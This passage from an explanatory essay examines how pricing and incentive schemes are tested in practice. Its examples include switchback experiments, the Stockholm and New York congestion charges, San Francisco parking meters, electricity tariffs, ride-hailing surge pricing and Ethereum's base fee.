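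Their other experiment changed the prices Airbnb suggested to hosts. The estimated share of interference was 54 percent, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. Many hosts ignore such suggestions, which dilutes any effect. Even a company with more than five million listings can therefore have too little data for a cluster test.

A switchback design alternates the treatment over time across the whole market instead of splitting the market into groups. According to *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), DoorDash, Lyft and Airbnb use such tests, but it is still hard to work out how large an effect a given test can detect.

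The length of each period matters because effects carry over from one period to the next. Suppose a driver bonus adds 10 rides in the hour it runs and 6 more in the next hour, because some drivers keep driving. A permanent bonus would add 16 rides an hour. If the platform switches the bonus on and off every hour, hours with the bonus gain 10 rides and hours without it gain 6, so the measured effect is only 4. With four-hour periods, the measured effect is 13. If the platform also ignores the first hour of each period, it measures the correct effect of 16.

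*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out another problem with regular switching. With hourly switching, the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. gets the same treatment every day, so the morning peak can look like an effect of the treatment. The paper instead draws the length of each period at random. In its best design, most periods end fairly soon after the carryover does, and a few end before it. A platform often doesn't know how long the carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops tests for how long it lasts and tries them on simulated ride-hailing prices, but treats choosing the length from the same data used to measure the effect as exploratory only.

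When drivers take weeks to change their habits, the test periods must be much longer. A city can switch a charge on for some months, then off, then on again. With so few switches, the effects of a recession or a new train line can be mistaken for effects of the charge, so the city also needs a comparison with places that had no charge.

### What past data can show

A designer who can't run a trial may turn to old records. Ratliff (2017), in *New Vistas in Urban Infrastructures*, says randomised trials are often infeasible in cities and proposes using the natural variation in large, frequent data sets instead. But past prices were usually set for a reason, such as high demand. Suppose a ride-hailing platform gets 100 requests an hour at the normal fare on quiet evenings, and 140 at 1.5 times that fare on busy evenings. Its records would seem to show that high prices attract riders.

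Sometimes part of the price is close to random. Uber's software used to compute a precise surge multiplier and round it to one decimal place, so a rider at 1.249 paid 1.2 times the normal fare and a rider at 1.251 paid 1.3 times. In a 2016 study, economists compared riders on either side of such thresholds to measure how individuals respond to price. This comparison can't measure the effect of raising the price for everyone, because that would also change waiting times.

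Records also contain little information about prices that nobody has charged. Stockholm raised its congestion charge in 2016, ten years after introducing it. Börjesson and Kristoffersson reported in 2018 that traffic responded much less to the increase, relative to its size, than to the original charge. They suggest that the drivers most sensitive to price had already gone. A linear extrapolation from the first response would have predicted a much larger drop in traffic than occurred.

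### Stockholm's charge

Stockholm's road charge came close to an on-off experiment. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers 10, 15 or 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, whenever they crossed a ring around the centre on a weekday. Traffic across the ring fell by roughly a fifth. Most of the lost traffic came back when the trial ended, and traffic fell again when the charge returned permanently in August 2007. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation because traffic rose when the charge was removed and fell when it was restored.

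Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues reported in 2012 that the reduction in traffic had grown slightly over five years, after allowing for outside factors. The charge only approximated a marginal-cost toll. It rose at busy times, but it was the same at every crossing point, however crowded the roads beyond it were. Cars that ran on alternative fuels were also exempt at first, although they take up as much road as other cars.

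### New York's charge

New York has charged cars for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. Most pay $9 a day at peak times and $2.25 overnight. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. The charge covers the whole zone, so the city couldn't randomise it, and the estimated size of its effect depends on the comparison used.

The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll. The MTA, the state's transport authority, based its no-toll baseline on counts from one Wednesday in October 2022 and one in October 2023, which it adjusted for the season using bridge and tunnel traffic data. If the number of vehicles without the toll would actually have been 3 percent below that baseline, the reduction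 would be about 8 percent.

SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the toll cameras' counts, finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier, so entries have not crept back up. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, while those by taxis and other hired cars rose by 2 percent.

The evidence on speed looks contradictory:

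| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps speeds in the zone | Estimate without the toll | 11% faster |
| MTA speeds in the zone and on its untolled highways, January to October 2025 | A year earlier | 4.6% faster |
| Taxi and ride-hailing trips within the zone, 2025 | 2024 | About 1% faster |
| Yellow-taxi speed indicator, 2026 | The city's open records | 6.5 mph, a record low |

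The 11 percent comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates what would have happened in New York without the toll from a combination of other large American cities, weighted so that together they tracked New York before the toll. The other rows are comparisons over time, so they miss any slowdown that the toll prevented. They also cover different vehicles, roads and hours. The 11 percent estimate is the best guide to what the toll did, provided nothing else that affected traffic changed in New York alone. The taxi figures are a better guide to what a passenger now experiences.

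Speeds were 15 percent higher in the first four months but 10 percent higher after that, as one would expect if some drivers came back once the roads were faster. A trial that ended in April 2025 would have overstated the lasting benefit by half.

The study also shows large-scale interference. Speeds rose by 6.4 percent on roads where at least 80 percent of drivers were going to or from the zone, and many of these roads lie outside the zone. Using them as the untreated comparison would have hidden more than half of the effect in the zone. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster. These trips vastly outnumber the tolled ones, so their small gains make up most of the total benefit to drivers.

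Claims about cleaner air need more caution. The MTA's first-anniversary press release, *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), reports a 22 percent fall in pollution in the zone. But the MTA's own evaluation found no significant change in fine particles or nitrogen oxides around the region, and Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles. *Congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (Spangler, 2026) describes an August 2026 city report that reached much the same result.

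State law required the toll to support 15 billion dollars of transit investment. The MTA's board approved a peak charge of 15 dollars, but the governor paused the scheme in June 2024, and it returned that November at 9 dollars. That price is not an estimate of the delay that a car causes, and a driver who spends ten minutes in the zone pays as much as one who circles for five hours.

Drivers respond to the toll's time-of-day pricing, the only feature that varies. Entries jump just before 5 a.m., when the weekday peak price begins, and again after it ends at 9 p.m. But this is weak evidence of what a higher toll would do, because leaving home ten minutes earlier is much easier than giving up the trip.

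In *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), a Transportation Research Board webinar, the analyst Charles Komanoff proposes a charge for hired cars that is closer to what theory recommends. Hired cars account for nearly half the miles driven in the zone. Passengers would pay 15 cents a minute in a taxi and 30 cents a minute in an app-based car, instead of the current per-trip surcharges. Using his own traffic model, he calculates that this would raise the toll's effect on speed from 4.3 to 6.4 percent without changing revenue, but the proposal is untested.

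### Parking prices in San Francisco

San Francisco used a feedback rule to set parking prices. The pilot began in 2011 and covered about 7,000 metered spaces, and the city aimed to keep each block between 60 and 80 percent full. Every couple of months it raised the hourly price by 25 cents on blocks above that range and lowered it by 25 or 50 cents on blocks below it. The city's transport agency reported in 2014 that the time drivers needed to find a space had fallen by 43 percent in the pilot areas and by 13 percent in comparison areas. Average meter prices fell slightly. The city later extended the rule to its other meters.

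This is the integral control described earlier, with a band in which the price doesn't move. The target is a rule of thumb, since the city did not calculate the delay that a parked car causes to people looking for a space. The steps are also small, so raising a block's price by 2 dollars takes about 16 months. The price changes slowly partly because drivers need time to notice. Ratliff cites studies in which drivers didn't know the price of parking and chose a spot based on past experience. Such drivers can't respond to a price until they have paid it.

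### Electricity prices

Randomised trials work better for electricity than for roads. A few hundred households hardly affect the wholesale price or each other, so the untreated group gives a fair comparison. The results are less useful for predicting what would happen if millions of households shifted their use to the same cheap hour.

Jessoe and Rapson reported in 2014 on a trial in Connecticut that raised household electricity prices for a few hours on selected days. Households that were only notified of the higher price cut their use by 0 to 7 percent, while those that also had a display showing their consumption cut it by 8 to 22 percent. A model with a fixed price sensitivity leaves out this effect of seeing one's own consumption.

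In a Japanese trial published in 2018, Ito, Ida and Tanaka compared high peak prices for electricity with requests to save it. Requests reduced consumption by about 8 percent at first, but the effect wore off as the requests continued. Prices reduced it by around 15 percent, and this effect showed little sign of fading over repeated events.

The effect of a tariff depends on who takes part as well as on the price. In a trial in Sacramento, about 20 percent of households joined a time-varying tariff when the utility invited them, while more than 90 percent stayed on it when the utility enrolled them and let them leave. Households that stayed by default responded less on average than volunteers, but there were so many more of them that the total reduction was larger. This inertia is convenient for the utility, but it also means that staying in a scheme is weak evidence that a customer benefits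 from it.

In theory, the price of electricity should follow the cost of supply from moment to moment, which is practical only if machines respond to it. *Transactive Energy System* (Li, Lian and colleagues, 2019) lists four field demonstrations between 2006 and 2015 in which devices took part in a local electricity market. In the earliest, on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, about a hundred homes had thermostats and water heaters that reacted to a new price every five minutes. The projects showed that such markets can run on a real grid, but they were too small to show what happens when a whole region's devices react to the same signal. The daily swings in the routing examples suggest that this should be tested separately.

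### Fares and bonuses in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing platforms can test a scheme by randomising offers to drivers, but the result may not carry over to a whole city. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall offered randomly chosen groups of Uber drivers in Boston a larger share of each fare in return for a fixed fee. A 10 percent rise in hourly pay led drivers to work roughly 12 percent more. Many drivers who would have earned more under the offer turned it down, so a platform can't assume that people accept every contract that benefits them.

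When pay rises for all drivers, they compete for the same passengers. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied Uber fare increases in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first, but the gain had disappeared after about eight weeks. Drivers were working longer hours and passengers were taking fewer trips, so cars spent more time empty. A one-month trial would therefore have overstated the lasting effect on earnings.

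Surge pricing raises fares where passengers outnumber drivers, which follows the theory more closely than any of the road charges. But multiplying fares can give drivers a reason to refuse short trips. Suppose a short trip pays 5 dollars, a long one pays 20, and a surge doubles both. The surge adds 20 dollars to the long trip but only 5 to the short one, and it may be over by the time the short trip ends, so a driver may earn more by refusing the short trip and waiting for a long one. Garg and Nazerzadeh found that adding a fixed sum to each trip instead largely removes this incentive. Uber has since moved towards paying drivers a surge bonus of this kind.

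Drivers have also manipulated the measurements that determine their pay, as happened with the inflated electricity baselines. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together just before flights landed. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers turned their apps back on to collect the higher fares. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that drivers in China were arranging fake rides to collect Uber's bonuses, which could exceed the fare. A trial can miss such tricks because people need time to discover them and tell each other about them.

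### Why real prices stay simple

Lawmakers may forbid the price that theory recommends. During a winter storm in February 2021, the wholesale price of electricity in Texas stayed at its cap of 9 dollars per kilowatt-hour for days. Customers of Griddy, which passed the wholesale price on, owed 360 dollars for a day's use of 40 kilowatt-hours. The price correctly reflected a severe shortage, but many customers had no practical way to respond. The Texas legislature then banned such plans for households. A tariff with a cap on the monthly bill would have kept some of the incentive, and lawmakers might have allowed it.

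Rule-making is also slow. Ratliff points out that policy changes on a drastically different timescale from users' decisions, data collection and the adoption of new technology. New York plans to raise its peak toll to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, regardless of how traffic changes in between. In the two-road example, daily adjustments brought the toll close to the right level in 16 days. An authority that can change its toll only twice in six years needs a good first guess far more than a good adjustment rule.

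Measurement tends to weaken once a scheme is running. After the first evaluation, the law requires the MTA to publish one only every two years, and the authority has stopped updating its public comparison with the baseline. Anyone can still see how many vehicles enter the zone, but it will be harder to estimate how many would have entered without the toll. Counts from before 2025 also generally did not separate vehicles that entered the zone from those that stayed on the untolled highways along its edges, so the MTA has to combine the two groups when it makes comparisons with earlier years.

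Public support for a scheme often comes only after it has started. A narrow majority of Stockholm's voters backed the congestion charge in a referendum after living with it for seven months. Support then grew for years, but fell after the city raised and extended the charge in 2016. Cook and colleagues cite two studies that found voters' opinion improved similarly after New York launched its charge. According to one of them, this happened because people find it hard to imagine how traffic will change once everybody faces the toll. A designer therefore has a reason to run a full trial before a vote, though this means starting a scheme that most people oppose.

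New York shows how hard that first step is. The economist William Vickrey proposed charging for Manhattan's roads in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city dropped another in 1987 and a third failed in the state legislature in 2008. The toll is still not secure. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a request from two suburban counties to pause it (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). Meyer and Colon, in *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026), count nine lawsuits that the MTA has successfully defended, but the federal government's attempt to end the toll was still before the appeals court at the end of November.

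### Two routes from theory to practice

Novikov describes two ways researchers have put incentive schemes into use. In one, economists who design markets usually start from one institution's problem, build a model, test it in a laboratory, implement the design, measure the result and publish corrections. US radio spectrum auctions are the best-known case, and raised more than $120 billion between 1994 and 2014. Each project is expensive and needs a client willing to share data.

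Burkov's school in Moscow instead built a catalogue of standard mechanisms. A consultant picks one, sets its parameters, tests it in a business game with the managers and fits it into the organisation. This is cheaper, but the results mostly stay inside the organisation, which helps explain why, as Novikov concedes, independent assessments are lacking.

One of the school's examples comes from Soviet steelworks, where experienced operators ignored a computer's recommendations, which were poor while the program was still learning. Designers of automated advice still face this problem. The program's designers then had a simulation estimate what each recommendation would have achieved. They rewarded operators who did better than this estimate and penalized those who did worse. By the school's own account, operators began to follow the model in normal situations and the economic benefit was significant.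 But an error in the simulation would lead the scheme to reward the wrong decisions, and no outsider seems to have checked.

After a Russian programme set up project offices in government departments in 2022, the share of project milestones completed late fell from over 20 percent to about 13 percent. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the offices, from easier deadlines or from changes in reporting.

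### Adaptive prices outside simulation

Simple feedback prices have worked in the field for years, including at San Francisco's parking meters and on Singapore's roads. Singapore reviews its road charges every few months and raises or lowers them to keep traffic within a target range of speeds. Novikov points to a faster example in Ethereum, a computer network that records payments and runs programs. Users pay a fee to have a transaction included in the next block of records. Since August 2021 the network has set a base fee from the size of the previous block. A full block, which is twice the target size, raises the fee by an eighth, and an empty one lowers it by an eighth. Ten full blocks in a row, which take about two minutes, more than triple the fee.

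The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to whoever assembles the block, which removes an obvious reason to fill blocks with fake transactions. Researchers have systematically analysed the incentives this rule creates, which Novikov notes is rare for a mechanism built into a network's own software. The network can change prices every few seconds because its software applies the rule automatically and users' programs can read the fee.

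All three rules steer use towards a target chosen in advance. None estimates agents' preferences or calculates the externality, as the newer methods do. The evidence for those methods in the papers discussed earlier still comes from mathematics or simulation.

The existing feedback schemes would be a natural place to start. A city that already changes parking prices every two months could let an adaptive rule set them in randomly chosen districts, within current legal limits, and keep the old rule in the others. The districts would have to be far enough apart that drivers don't simply park in the next one. The trial would also test the proofs' assumptions about how drivers respond.
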